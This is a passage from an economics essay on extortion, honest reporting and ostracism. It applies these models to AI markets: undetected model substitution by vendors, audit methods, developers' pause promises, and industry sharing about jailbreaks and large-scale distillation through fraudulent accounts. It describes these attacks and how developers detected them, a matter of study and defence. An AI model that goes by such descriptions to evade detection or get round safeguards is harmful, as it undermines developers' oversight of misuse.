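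which requires L to be at least 16.7. Petra then pays 13.3 for each job. The contractor keeps 3.3 after his costs, and she keeps 6.7. Her future profit is worth 4 × 6.7, or 26.7, so later contractors can make a complaint costly enough.

The scheme would fail if the investigator were slightly worse. If he gave credit to 30 per cent of idle contractors, L would have to be 20 and Petra would pay 16 for each job. She would keep only 4 a year, so her future profit would be worth 16, and no complaint could cost her 20. Paying each contractor more reduces the future profit Petra stands to lose, and so reduces the loss that any other contractor's complaint could cause her.

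Barron and Guo's general condition has the same two parts. Let c(e) be the agent's cost of effort e, and γ(e) the chance that the investigation gives him credit. If extra effort never raises that chance faster than earlier effort did, the scheme can support effort e in every period when

c′(e)/γ′(e) ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (e − c(e) − u(e)).

The left side is the leverage needed to make the agent choose e, which is large when the investigation responds little to effort. The right side is what the principal can lose after giving each agent the surplus u(e) that keeps him from idling. That surplus equals γ(e)c′(e)/γ′(e) − c(e), or zero if this expression is negative.

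The two sides will disagree about who should investigate. Petra wants accuracy, while contractors do better under a lenient investigator who often credits them with work they didn't do. Barron and Guo point out that this disagreement matters when a union decides how to investigate its own members' grievances. Petra cannot run the investigation herself, because she could escape punishment for not paying by fabricating evidence that the contractor was idle.

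### Investigating the payment

A record of whether Petra paid does not show whether the contractor had earned the payment, even though the complaint is about payment. Once he has made his threat, the best amount for Petra to pay is the same whether he worked or not, so if there is only one such amount, she pays it either way.

The exception arises when Petra is exactly indifferent between paying two amounts. Suppose everyone can see what she pays, and later contractors punish any payment other than 10 with a loss of exactly 10. An idle contractor cannot get her to pay 9, because paying 9 would bring on the punishment anyway. If he demands 10, she loses as much by paying as by refusing. She can therefore refuse him and still be willing to pay a contractor who works.

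This solution depends on Petra choosing correctly between options that are equally good for her, and it seldom survives mistakes in the record. Let φ(s) be the chance that an imperfect record shows "paid" when she pays s. For any work to take place, there must be a payment s* to a working agent and some smaller amount ŝ such that the cost of the work is no more than s* − ŝ and

φ′(s*) = [φ(s*) − φ(ŝ)]/(s* − ŝ).

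The curve φ must also not bend upwards at s*. But if each extra unit of payment always adds less to the chance of a "paid" record than the one before, no pair of amounts satisfies the equation and nobody works. Even when a suitable pair exists, the principal must sometimes be punished even though she has paid. Barron and Guo therefore consider such investigations unreliable as well as wasteful.

### Relationships that outlast the job

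A continuing relationship can protect the principal by rewarding her for refusing to give in to threats. Suppose that after each job Petra and the contractor share a maintenance arrangement worth v more to each of them if it goes well than if it goes badly. Each wants to cooperate only if the other does, so either outcome can sustain itself. They can therefore let it go badly if Petra refuses to pay for real work or if she pays an idle contractor who threatens her.

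Let M be the cost to her of a bad message. Refusing a contractor who worked costs her M + v, so she will pay him up to that amount. Giving in to an idle one costs her v on top of the payment, so he can extort at most M − v, or nothing if v is larger than M. If M is at least v, working therefore raises the contractor's pay by up to 2v. Idling also costs him v directly, which he loses if the arrangement goes badly or, in Barron and Guo's construction, pays Petra as a fine to save it. He can be willing to work as long as

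c(e) ≤ 3v.

For the job that costs 10, v must be at least 3.3. Petra must also be patient enough for messages about her to matter. Making M larger than v does not relax the limit, because it raises what both kinds of contractor can demand by the same amount. The draft also covers agents who meet the principal repeatedly, and finds that the work an agent will do approaches zero as his chance of meeting her again does.

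Barron and Guo give General Motors' plant in Fremont, California, in the 1980s as an example of a relationship that was too weak. Workers there avoided punishment for absenteeism and for taking drugs during working hours by threatening to file grievances. Productivity was low and the plant closed. Toyota later reopened it in a joint venture with General Motors, kept almost all of the unionised workforce and achieved much higher productivity. The recovery suggests that the workers were not the problem, but a change of management alters many things at once, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better relationships.

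### How this fits with honest reporting

Ali and Miller find that when only one side is tempted to cheat, the need for honest reporting places no extra limit on trade. Barron and Guo also assume that only one side can gain by withholding what it owes, but they find no trade, because their reporter can commit to a threat to make a false report.

Sara's market shows how a threat could affect Ali and Miller's equilibrium. She sold goods for 16 that cost her 9, and her future trade with Bob and Dan was worth 14. Suppose Bob demands goods without paying and threatens, if she refuses, to stop buying from her and tell everyone that she robbed him. By refusing, she would lose the 14 and have only her chance of cheating Dan, worth 5. That would leave her 9 worse off, so she would rather give Bob goods that cost her 8.

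In Ali and Miller's equilibrium, Bob gains nothing from such a threat because Sara expects him to report truthfully whatever she does. Ali and Miller acknowledge that extortion could destroy both honest reporting and cooperation, but they point out that when reporters cannot commit, Barron and Guo's setting also has equilibria in which honest reports support something like ostracism. Barron and Guo agree, and the arrangement in which Petra pays every working contractor is one such equilibrium. Ali and Miller's result therefore still shows what is possible without commitment.

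The dispute is about what a reporter does when he has nothing left at stake. Once Petra has paid or refused, her contractor gains nothing from either message, so he is willing to tell the truth but equally willing to carry out a threat. Barron and Guo prove in their draft that any outcome possible with commitment is also an equilibrium outcome without it. They conclude that assuming commitment forces nobody to act against his own interest and only selects among equilibria that already exist.

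They also drop the commitment assumption and give agents a very slight preference for keeping their word. Again, no agent works in any equilibrium of the basic model. But if agents have an equally slight preference for telling the truth, including about their own idleness, full cooperation is possible again. Neither preference is implausible, and the students who paid to leave ratings in Bolton and colleagues' experiment may have had a preference for telling the truth.

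Barron and Guo give a reason to expect extortion anyway. An agent who extorts earns more than one who tells the truth, so he would like principals to believe he carries out his threats. It is less clear how he would convince them, since each agent in the model meets the principal only once. If later agents also learned of his reputation, they might ignore his messages. Barron and Guo leave how such reputations form to future research.

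A version of the argument also holds when the principal and agent bargain over which message the agent will send, rather than one party dictating terms. The agent again works only if working increases his leverage. This connects extortion to the theory of groups that agree to depart from an arrangement together. Ali and Liu (2026) develop that theory for repeated dealings, with and without transferable payoffs, but apply it to wage transparency, not false reports.

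The most useful version for real markets is one in which only some agents extort. Suppose a fifth of Petra's contractors do, and a bad report costs her 10. She pays 10 to everyone but gets work from only four in five, so her average profit falls from 10 to 6. Her future profits are still worth 24, which is enough to keep her paying. She will keep paying as long as no more than three-eighths of contractors extort. At that share, her average profit is 2.5 and her future profits are worth exactly 10. If the share rises further, even the honest contractors will stop working, because her future profits will be worth too little to make her pay them.

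In Barron and Guo's fuller version, agents differ in how hard it is for them to make a threat believable, and harsher punishment tempts more of them to do it. The best punishment is therefore typically milder than it would be if nobody could extort, although honest agents then do less work.

### Hosts, sellers and a bank

Barron and Guo's main real-world example is Airbnb, where hosts and guests review each other. In 2019 the journalist Allie Conti described in *Vice* a network of hosts who changed guests' accommodation at the last minute. Airbnb let guests ask for a refund in such cases, but the hosts discouraged them from asking by writing scathing reviews of those who complained. The guest corresponds to the principal in the model, because she deals with many hosts and needs a good record to rent from the next one.

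LAist reports that Conti's investigation led to two cousins, Shray Goel and Shaunik Raheja, and that the FBI contacted *Vice* about the claims. According to the Justice Department, the cousins took more than 10,000 Airbnb bookings, worth over $7 million, in 2018 and 2019. In April 2026 Goel pleaded guilty to wire fraud and Raheja to obstruction of justice. *Calabasas Man Gets Prison for Online Rental Scam* (2026) reports that Goel was sentenced to a year and a day in prison, and *Jail time for Airbnb scammer* (Abel, 2026) reports that he was also fined $15,000.

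The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Two Cousins Plead Guilty to Federal Crimes* (2026) confirms that the two hosts posted fake negative reviews of guests who criticised their listings or exposed the fraud. It does not mention any warnings to guests beforehand. The evidence that fear of reviews kept guests from seeking refunds comes instead from Conti's reporting.

The cousins also used fake host names and, in some cases, other people's identities, which let them keep listing properties after one platform banned them in 2015. They removed listings with bad reviews and posted them again as new. Conti argued that Airbnb attracted such hosts because opening several accounts was easy. This fits Barron and Guo's prediction that extorters will gather wherever reports have influence and nobody checks the reporter. They advise Airbnb to investigate hosts as well as guests, and to give a host's bad review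 more weight when the evidence suggests that he provided what he promised.

Barron and Guo interpret the early history of eBay the same way, with sellers as the extorters. Barring sellers from giving negative ratings helped there, but this remedy works only when a site can do without one side's reports. Buyers make threats too, and a market that relies on them to expose bad sellers cannot bar their negative ratings. Britain's competition authority has noted that customers sometimes threaten bad reviews to get discounts. Etsy, an online marketplace, forbids buyers to use a negative review to force a refund or extra goods, but acknowledges in its policy that it can do little about threats made outside its messaging system.

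Threats can also come from an employer. In 2016, former employees of the American bank Wells Fargo alleged that it had punished them for speaking up about fraudulent practices by falsely reporting them for unethical behaviour to FINRA, the body through which American securities firms share reports of misconduct. FINRA passed the reports on to other firms that might have hired the employees. The roles in this alleged case differ from those in Barron and Guo's model, because the reporter was a large, long-lived company and its targets were individuals with careers to lose.

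Passing reports through a central body creates another opportunity for extortion. Barron and Guo credit the economist Avinash Dixit with perhaps the first formal model of misused collective punishment, in his 2003 article *On Modes of Economic Governance* and a later book. In his model, the central enforcer is the extorter, not an ordinary trader. A central body can investigate complaints before passing them on, which individual traders usually cannot do, but whoever controls its records has leverage over everyone listed in them.

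## Which side is tempted in AI dealings

Ali and Miller do not discuss AI. To extend their results to AI firms, we need to ask five questions about each dealing. Who performs first? What can the other side withhold immediately if that performance is bad? What do contracts or audits already secure? Who sees the cheating? Whom does it hurt?

Which side is tempted to cheat depends on the order of moves and the contract, and the answer can differ within a single contract. For example, a deployer who has paid in advance cannot cheat over the bill but can still misuse the model. A report of cheating also needs a witness, and a witness who lost nothing may have little reason to report it.

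### Deployers who break the terms of use

When the issue is how a deployer uses a model, the developer carries out its side of the deal first. It gives the deployer access through an API, a connection that lets the deployer's software send requests to the model. The deployer then decides what to do with the answers. It could gain by using them to train a competing model or by reselling the service without approval, but Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit both.

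Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or anyone using the customer's product, is breaking these rules. Suspension stops further requests but does not recover the answers the deployer already has. The dealing therefore matches the version of Ali and Miller's market in which sellers deliver first and only buyers gain by cheating. Developers are the side that could report honestly, as long as they are not tempted to cheat in the same dealing.

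Developers can see some of this cheating because requests pass through their computers. Anthropic can also require customers to help it verify who they are and how they use the service. But under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic generally cannot see what customers send to its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. The exception is its "Covered Models", for which customers agree to safety reviews even if Anthropic had promised not to keep their data. No developer can see what happens to an answer after it leaves the service, and a customer who saves answers to train a rival model may look like any other heavy user.

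A deployer who copies the model hurts the developer, but one who uses it to defraud strangers may be a profitable customer who pays on time, and the developer loses that income by cutting him off. Anthropic's customers must also cover Anthropic's losses if a third party sues over their misuse, which reduces what the misuse costs Anthropic. A developer may therefore have more reason to report copying than fraud.

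Even if every developer hears that a deployer has cheated and bars it, the deployer may still be able to buy access through unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, which resell access to models such as GPT-5, including in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found these services in the code behind 187 academic papers.

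### Vendors who change what they sell

A deployer who pays in advance, sends in data and builds a product around a model has done its part of the deal before the vendor does. The vendor then decides which model to run, what to do with the data and whether to launch a similar product. The vendor can immediately withhold service from a deployer who doesn't pay, so only the vendor gains by cheating. Deployers are in the same position as Ali and Miller's buyers and could report honestly on vendors.

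Contracts protect deployers' data better than they protect the quality of the service. Anthropic may not train models on commercial customers' content unless they opt in, and it must treat that content as confidential. In an agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI promises, with some exceptions, not to use customers' content to train models or "otherwise for commercial advantage". But Anthropic provides its service "as is", without a warranty. In most disputes, it owes nothing for a customer's lost profits, and its total liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

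Anthropic's customers may not use its service to build a competing product, but Anthropic does not promise to stay out of their markets. The confidentiality clause should stop Anthropic from using a customer's private data to copy a product, but not from imitating a product that anyone can see. The suppliers Bernstein describes faced a similar risk when they showed a manufacturer a better design.

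A deployer will notice if its vendor launches a rival product, but it is much less likely to notice if the vendor runs a cheaper model under the same name.

### Can customers tell which model they are getting?

One way to cut costs is quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a customer could detect this. They trained programs to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantized version, but these were right only about 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same method had told different models apart about 98 per cent of the time. Asking a model directly did not help much either. Its answers often identified the model's family correctly, but gave the correct size or precision less than 5 per cent of the time.

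A statistical comparison with answers from the genuine model worked better for a large model, but it failed when the provider swapped only a fifth of the answers. Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each fragment of text. To use them, a customer needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison and a provider that reveals the figures, which Anthropic did not do in March 2025.

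Customers can check open-weight models more easily, because the developer has published the model's weights and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to do this by replaying a provider's answers on a trusted copy, and reports that more than 98 per cent of text fragments match when both sides use the same random seed. Cai and colleagues found that whole answers from different providers never exactly matched the answers from the researchers' own copies. The two findings are compatible, because a single different fragment spoils an exact match. Customers should therefore count the differences rather than expect none.

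Such checks do find problems. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by Gao and colleagues of 31 services running Meta's open-weight Llama models in 2024. Answers from 11 of the services differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released.

Customers of a closed model have no genuine copy to test the service against, so they can compare it only with its own past answers. This can reveal a change but not which model is running. Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defences and found that customers need the provider's help to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. Customers also cannot check the bill when a provider charges for hidden reasoning, which is often more than ten times as long as the visible answer.

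*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. It also reports that two providers would not give details when asked about earlier changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for ways to make such monitoring cheap enough for ordinary users. But a change does not prove cheating, since the provider may have fixed a fault or improved the model.

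Developers could make checking easier but mostly do not. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine developers. All of them gave their models dated or numbered versions, but none let outsiders verify that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Replicate, a company that hosts other firms' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so fixed and checkable versions are practical.

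Resellers are easier to test because the developer's own service provides a reference. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's using facts so obscure that a model can only just recall them. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 models sold by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed test does not prove which model was running or that the reseller meant to deceive anyone.

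Several proposals would let customers check closed models too. A provider could run the model inside secure hardware that certifies what is running, which Cai and colleagues found slowed a busy service by less than 3 per cent. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a mathematical proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer without learning the model's numbers. Both methods need the provider to take part. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) instead uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that customers already receive. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) advises deployers to test each update before they adopt it, which protects their products even if they never learn why the model changed.

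Poor visibility weakens ostracism even when every witness is honest. Suppose customers notice a given act of cheating with probability d, and the news then reaches all B of them at once. If they pay the full value of the service, the benchmark becomes

c(q)/q = dBλ/(r + dBλ).

With ten customers and λ = r = 1, a vendor can sustain a ratio of up to 0.91 if customers notice every act. If they notice one act in ten, the limit falls to 0.5, the same as for a vendor with a single customer who notices every act. If they notice one in a hundred, it falls to 0.09.

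Customers who look for evidence of cheating may also risk losing access. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that forbid benchmarking or could be read that way. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause about competing products, and the press reported that benchmarking was among its concerns. A deployer that tests for a swapped model could give the vendor a reason to suspend its account, so fear of retaliation might keep the deployer quiet, as it did buyers on eBay.

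### When both sides can cheat in one contract

Many contracts combine these temptations. If a deployer pays at the end of each month, it can misuse the model or refuse to pay, while the vendor can provide a worse model than it promised. Both sides are then tempted to cheat, but four kinds of contract term can help prevent one side from cheating.

Prepayment removes the deployer's temptation not to pay. Anthropic may require it, and under OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) customers can buy credits in advance. The vendor's temptation is smaller if customers prepay for short periods. At r = 0.5, a vendor that collects fees yearly can sustain a ratio of 1/1.5, or 0.67, with a single customer. If it collects monthly, λ is 12 and the ratio rises to 12/12.5, or 0.96, because the vendor can take only one month's money before it loses the customer. This works only if the customer notices the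 cheating within the month. Prepayment does not stop the deployer from misusing the model.

With escrow, a third party holds the deployer's money and releases it when the service passes an agreed test. If the deployer runs the test, it is still tempted to fail a good service to avoid paying. If the third party runs it, the deployer can no longer withhold payment unfairly. The vendor may still be tempted to do well in the test and run a cheaper model afterwards, but deployers could then report on the vendor honestly.

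Under staged access, a deployer starts with a limited service and gets more as it builds a record. Anthropic, for example, can reserve some models and features for customers it has approved through a trusted-access programme. A new deployer can steal little at first, and it has more to lose by the time it can steal more. But staged access removes the temptation entirely only if misuse is unprofitable at every stage.

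Audit rights let one firm inspect the other, but existing rights may not cover the conduct that matters. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers can audit how the company handles personal data, at most once a year and at their own expense, but not which model it runs. The results are OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer who finds a breach could stop buying but could not freely warn others. An audit clause would better support ostracism if it let the auditor publish whether the vendor passed.

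Taken together, the Anthropic terms bind the customer more tightly than the supplier, much as franchise contracts do. That should make deployers the more reliable reporters, but developers are better placed to see cheating. A developer's own temptation to cheat may still do little harm to the honesty of its reports. If it bars one of several thousand customers, it loses almost none of its future business, whereas Bob kept quiet about Ann because she was half of what he had to lose. The developer's other customers therefore have little reason to trust it less.

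### Developers who promise each other caution

In September 2026 OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He spoke days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for restraint in developing the most advanced systems, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. If the three companies promised one another to pause a risky kind of training, each could gain by secretly continuing while the other two waited.

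Changing the order of moves would not help much. A developer that pauses first gives its rivals time to catch up, and it cannot recover that time if they don't pause. Since every party is tempted, Ali and Miller's negative theorem fits this case more closely. If OpenAI learned that Google had resumed training, it could tell Anthropic, but Anthropic would then probably resume too. OpenAI might do better to say nothing and quietly resume training while Anthropic was still paused.

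With only three developers, the forgiveness scheme in Ali and Miller's earlier article cannot help, but their scheme for making amends might. It would require a developer that broke the promise to hold back for a while as the others went ahead.

The theorem is still only an analogy, because it concerns private trades between pairs, while in a race each developer's actions affect all its rivals. Ann could cheat Bob and still work honestly with Carol, so a warning could save Carol. Google could not pause training for OpenAI alone. If it broke a promise to pause, it would break it to OpenAI and Anthropic at once, and a warning could not save a later victim.

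The other two could not shun Google within the agreement either. Google would gain if they kept waiting, and if they resumed training, they would hurt each other as well as Google. Resuming training is thus closer to contagion than to ostracism. They could punish Google alone only through some other dealing, such as by cutting off its access to their models. Much of the harm from a reckless release would also fall on the public, who made no promise and may have no way to punish the developer.

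Developers also have different information about each other than the model assumes. A release is public, so a third developer would see it, and a promise to delay one is fairly easy to police. A training run inside a company is much easier to hide. Republican senator Jim Banks and Democratic senator Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law that would let AI companies share information about certain dangers, including loss of control over their systems. Lehane said OpenAI did not think the three companies needed a waiver to coordinate on safety. Either way, being allowed to share information would not give a developer a reason to reveal that a rival had broken a promise.

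Outside enforcement might remove the temptation to cheat for some developers. If a regulator could reliably hold OpenAI and Anthropic to the pause, neither could gain by hiding what it knew about Google. The regulator would have to remove the temptation for the developers it relied on as reporters, but it would not have to watch all three equally well.

| | Deployer may misuse a model | Vendor may change the service | Both may cheat in one contract | Developers promise caution |
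|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs first | The developer, by giving access | The deployer, by paying and sending data | It depends on the promise | Nobody; all must hold back at once |
| What the other side can withhold at once | Payment, unless the deployer has prepaid | The service | Payment or service, depending on the contract | Nothing that restores lost time |
| What contracts or audits secure | Payment and identity, but misuse only partly | Some uses of data, but little about quality | Often payment; rarely which model runs | Little without an outside enforcer |
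| Who sees the cheating | The developer sees many requests but not later use | Customers can check open-weight models but see only changes in closed ones | Each firm sees part of what the other does | Everyone sees releases; few outsiders see training |
| Whom it hurts | The developer or strangers | The deployer and its customers | Either firm | Rivals and the public |
| Closest result | One-sided: developers can report honestly | One-sided: deployers can report honestly what they can see | Two-sided until a term fully secures one side | Two-sided, by analogy |

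### How much there is to lose

When developers report on deployers, the benchmark depends on S, the number of developers whose business a cheat could lose. If news reached all of them at once, the limit would be

c(q)/q = Sλ/(r + Sλ).

Suppose a deployer deals with each developer once a year and r = 1. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models good enough for its product, the limit is 0.75. If one of the three left the market, the limit would fall to 0.67. If all nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offered good enough models, it would be 0.90.

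A developer has far more partners to lose than a customer does. If it had a thousand customers and they all heard about its cheating at once, its limit would be 0.999. Customers' reports could therefore restrain a developer much more than developers' reports could restrain a customer. This advantage shrinks quickly if customers have trouble detecting the cheating. If each act had only a one in a thousand chance of detection, the same developer's limit would be 0.5.

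The formula also assumes that the parties care about future trade. That seems reasonable for a large developer that expects to serve the same customers next year, but it fits resellers badly. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the services had already closed. Someone who opens an account to commit a single fraud has even less future trade to lose. At r = 5, the limit with three developers falls from 0.75 to 0.38.

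A race could also have a short horizon, even if the companies in it last for decades. A developer that expected one breakthrough to put it permanently ahead would care little about its rivals' future cooperation. Their threat to stop cooperating would then deter it least just before the release that worried them most.

For deployers, the formula probably overstates the threat even when the horizon is long, because a deployer may need only one good model and can switch between suppliers. If a deployer makes one purchase a year in total, the limit is 0.5 however many developers there are, and even that requires every developer to refuse to sell to it. If one keeps selling, the deployer loses little more than the cost of switching. If an open-weight model is good enough, the deployer can run it without depending on any developer.

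## AI developers warning one another about customers

In March 2025, six American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to their AI models through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit to which they all belong. Some of them have since used the Forum to compare signs that customers were copying their models. This is the closest counterpart in the AI industry to Ali and Miller's market, in which sellers deliver first and report on buyers who cheat.

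### What the six companies may share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can share under the agreement. The first is weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, along with information about who may be responsible. The third is dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. A warning about a customer would normally have to fall under the second category.

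The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also limits members to nine uses of the information: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. Refusing to serve a customer is not on the list. But because members may monitor for misuse, one could presumably search its own records for a customer another member had warned about, then suspend him under its own terms. The customer would lose both suppliers, although each would have made its own decision.

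The Frontier Model Forum has published little about the results. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, its progress update from February 2026, says that members had shared security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had used some of this material to write guidance on prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. In May it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It has not published how many reports members sent, who sent them, whom they concerned, or whether any customer lost service as a result.

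Keeping names secret makes sense, since publishing them could alert an attacker or ruin an innocent customer. But the missing totals weaken deterrence, because a customer who does not know that developers act on one another's warnings has no reason to fear those warnings.

### Copying a model through its answers

The best-documented case of sharing concerns distillation, the standard technique of training one model on another's answers. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academics often distil companies' models for research. She said that people largely accept such research as long as it does not produce a commercial competitor. Developers object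 when someone uses their models' answers to build a rival product, which their terms of service forbid.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

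Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts. Someone distilling a model might send tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill, from hundreds of accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

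Anthropic said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it work out who they were. It was also sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Two months later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's account suggests that some sharing had started earlier.

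The companies seem to have cooperated only on detecting distillation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article by supporters of a bill to protect such sharing, quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. He said members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. His account is consistent with Bloomberg's if the companies compare evidence and then respond separately.

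The three Chinese companies are an odd test of ostracism because they had no legitimate business with Anthropic to lose. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the threat of a ban could not deter them. Warnings about them could help only by making it harder for them to get access. An American start-up that depends on Claude and two rival models would have much more to lose if all three developers refused to serve it.

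The warnings may not have kept Moonshot out either. According to Just Security, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's later Fable model while developing Kimi K3. If he is right, Moonshot could still use Anthropic's models months after Anthropic publicly named it.

People disagree about how much developers lose from distillation. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a House subcommittee that distillation lets foreign rivals speed up their own development, and that the copies lack the originals' safeguards. Just Security reports that he also blamed it for helping to shrink the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Toner thought distillation gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. She said it cannot reproduce a whole model and works only as part of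 a larger training process. Distillation can still be worth stopping even if it explains only part of a rival's progress.

### An exchange for incidents

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a broader scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (Axios, *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, 2026). Companies would use it to report incidents involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computer systems with some independence.

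The exchange would collect confidential reports of security incidents and near misses, tell the organisations affected, and publish advice based on what went wrong. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. They would have to tell customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours.

In *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the Linux Foundation, a leading member of the alliance, compares the plan to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. It says the exchange would focus on shared learning instead of "blame or enforcement". Jacob Krell, a security specialist interviewed in Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026), expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because companies never publish them.

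A company reporting to this exchange would often be disclosing its own failures. In Ali and Miller's equilibrium, sellers say nothing about themselves because they would lose customers if they confessed. Confidentiality reduces that risk, but it also means that other companies may never learn whom to avoid. The exchange could therefore improve everyone's defences without deterring anyone from cheating. It would also have a large gap in coverage at first, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belonged to the alliance when it made the proposal.

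### Would a developer want to warn its rivals?

In Ali and Miller's model, a cheated seller neither gains nor loses by reporting honestly. A developer whose model someone is copying has a stronger motive to report. Suppose a copied model would take business worth 10 from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic bans the copier without warning the others, the copier can collect answers from OpenAI, build much the same model and still cost Anthropic about 10. Anthropic would therefore be willing to pay up to 10 for a warning that stopped the copying everywhere.

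The incentive to warn weakens if the copier mainly hurts whichever developer it copies. Anthropic said that each campaign had aimed at the abilities that most set Claude apart, including coding and the use of software tools. A copier that moved to OpenAI might likewise go after whatever OpenAI does best. If OpenAI then lost 24 and the other two developers lost 3 each, a warning would save Anthropic only 3, and it might gain more than that from having a weaker competitor. Anthropic could still warn OpenAI to keep receiving OpenAI's warnings. The three companies have shared some information, which suggests that their common interest has been strong enough so far, at least for detecting copiers.

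Banning a distiller costs a developer little income. If each of the 16 million exchanges had brought Anthropic five cents, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would have been $800,000. Toner puts the cost of creating a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that receives a warning also benefits from acting on it, since the copier may use its answers next. Shunning the copier is therefore in the developer's own interest, as it was for Greif's merchants when they turned away an agent who was likely to rob them too.

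A warning may also reveal how a developer detects misuse, or that its defences failed. In its May brief, the Forum said that sharing quickly loses value if members fear it will expose them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It also advised against letting a voluntary report trigger a legal duty to report an incident, because companies would then share less.

A developer could also send a false warning about a good customer who was about to leave for a rival, much as Argentine banks marked down borrowers they wanted to keep. A rival that already served the customer could check the warning against its own records. A false warning would be most useful to the sender when the customer was new to the rival, which would then have no records to check. Nothing public suggests that a developer has done this. The Forum could make false warnings harder to send by asking members to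 include technical evidence along with the customer's name.

Developers have much less reason to warn one another about paying customers who defraud outsiders. If Anthropic bans a scammer and he moves to Google, Anthropic gains nothing by warning Google, so even the small effort of preparing a report could deter it. If Google did receive a warning, it would have to give up the scammer's fees to protect people who are not its customers.

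Developers may still act against such customers out of concern for the victims, or because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Their shared interest is probably strongest for the gravest harms, since a biological attack carried out with one company's model could lead to stricter rules for all of them. The Forum's agreement focuses on such risks. Toner lists ordinary scams among the common types of misuse that developers try to detect, but scams do not fit clearly into any of the agreement's three categories, and developers have a weaker motive to share reports of them.

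Even when every member shares reports, a banned customer can go to a company outside the group. According to Just Security, the Forum's members did not include Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any start-up. The Forum said in February that it planned to try sharing with other leading developers, which would help more than collecting more reports from companies already taking part.

### Banned customers who return under new names

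Ostracism also fails if a cheat can change his name. Anthropic found that distillers bought access through resellers that ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. Whenever Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

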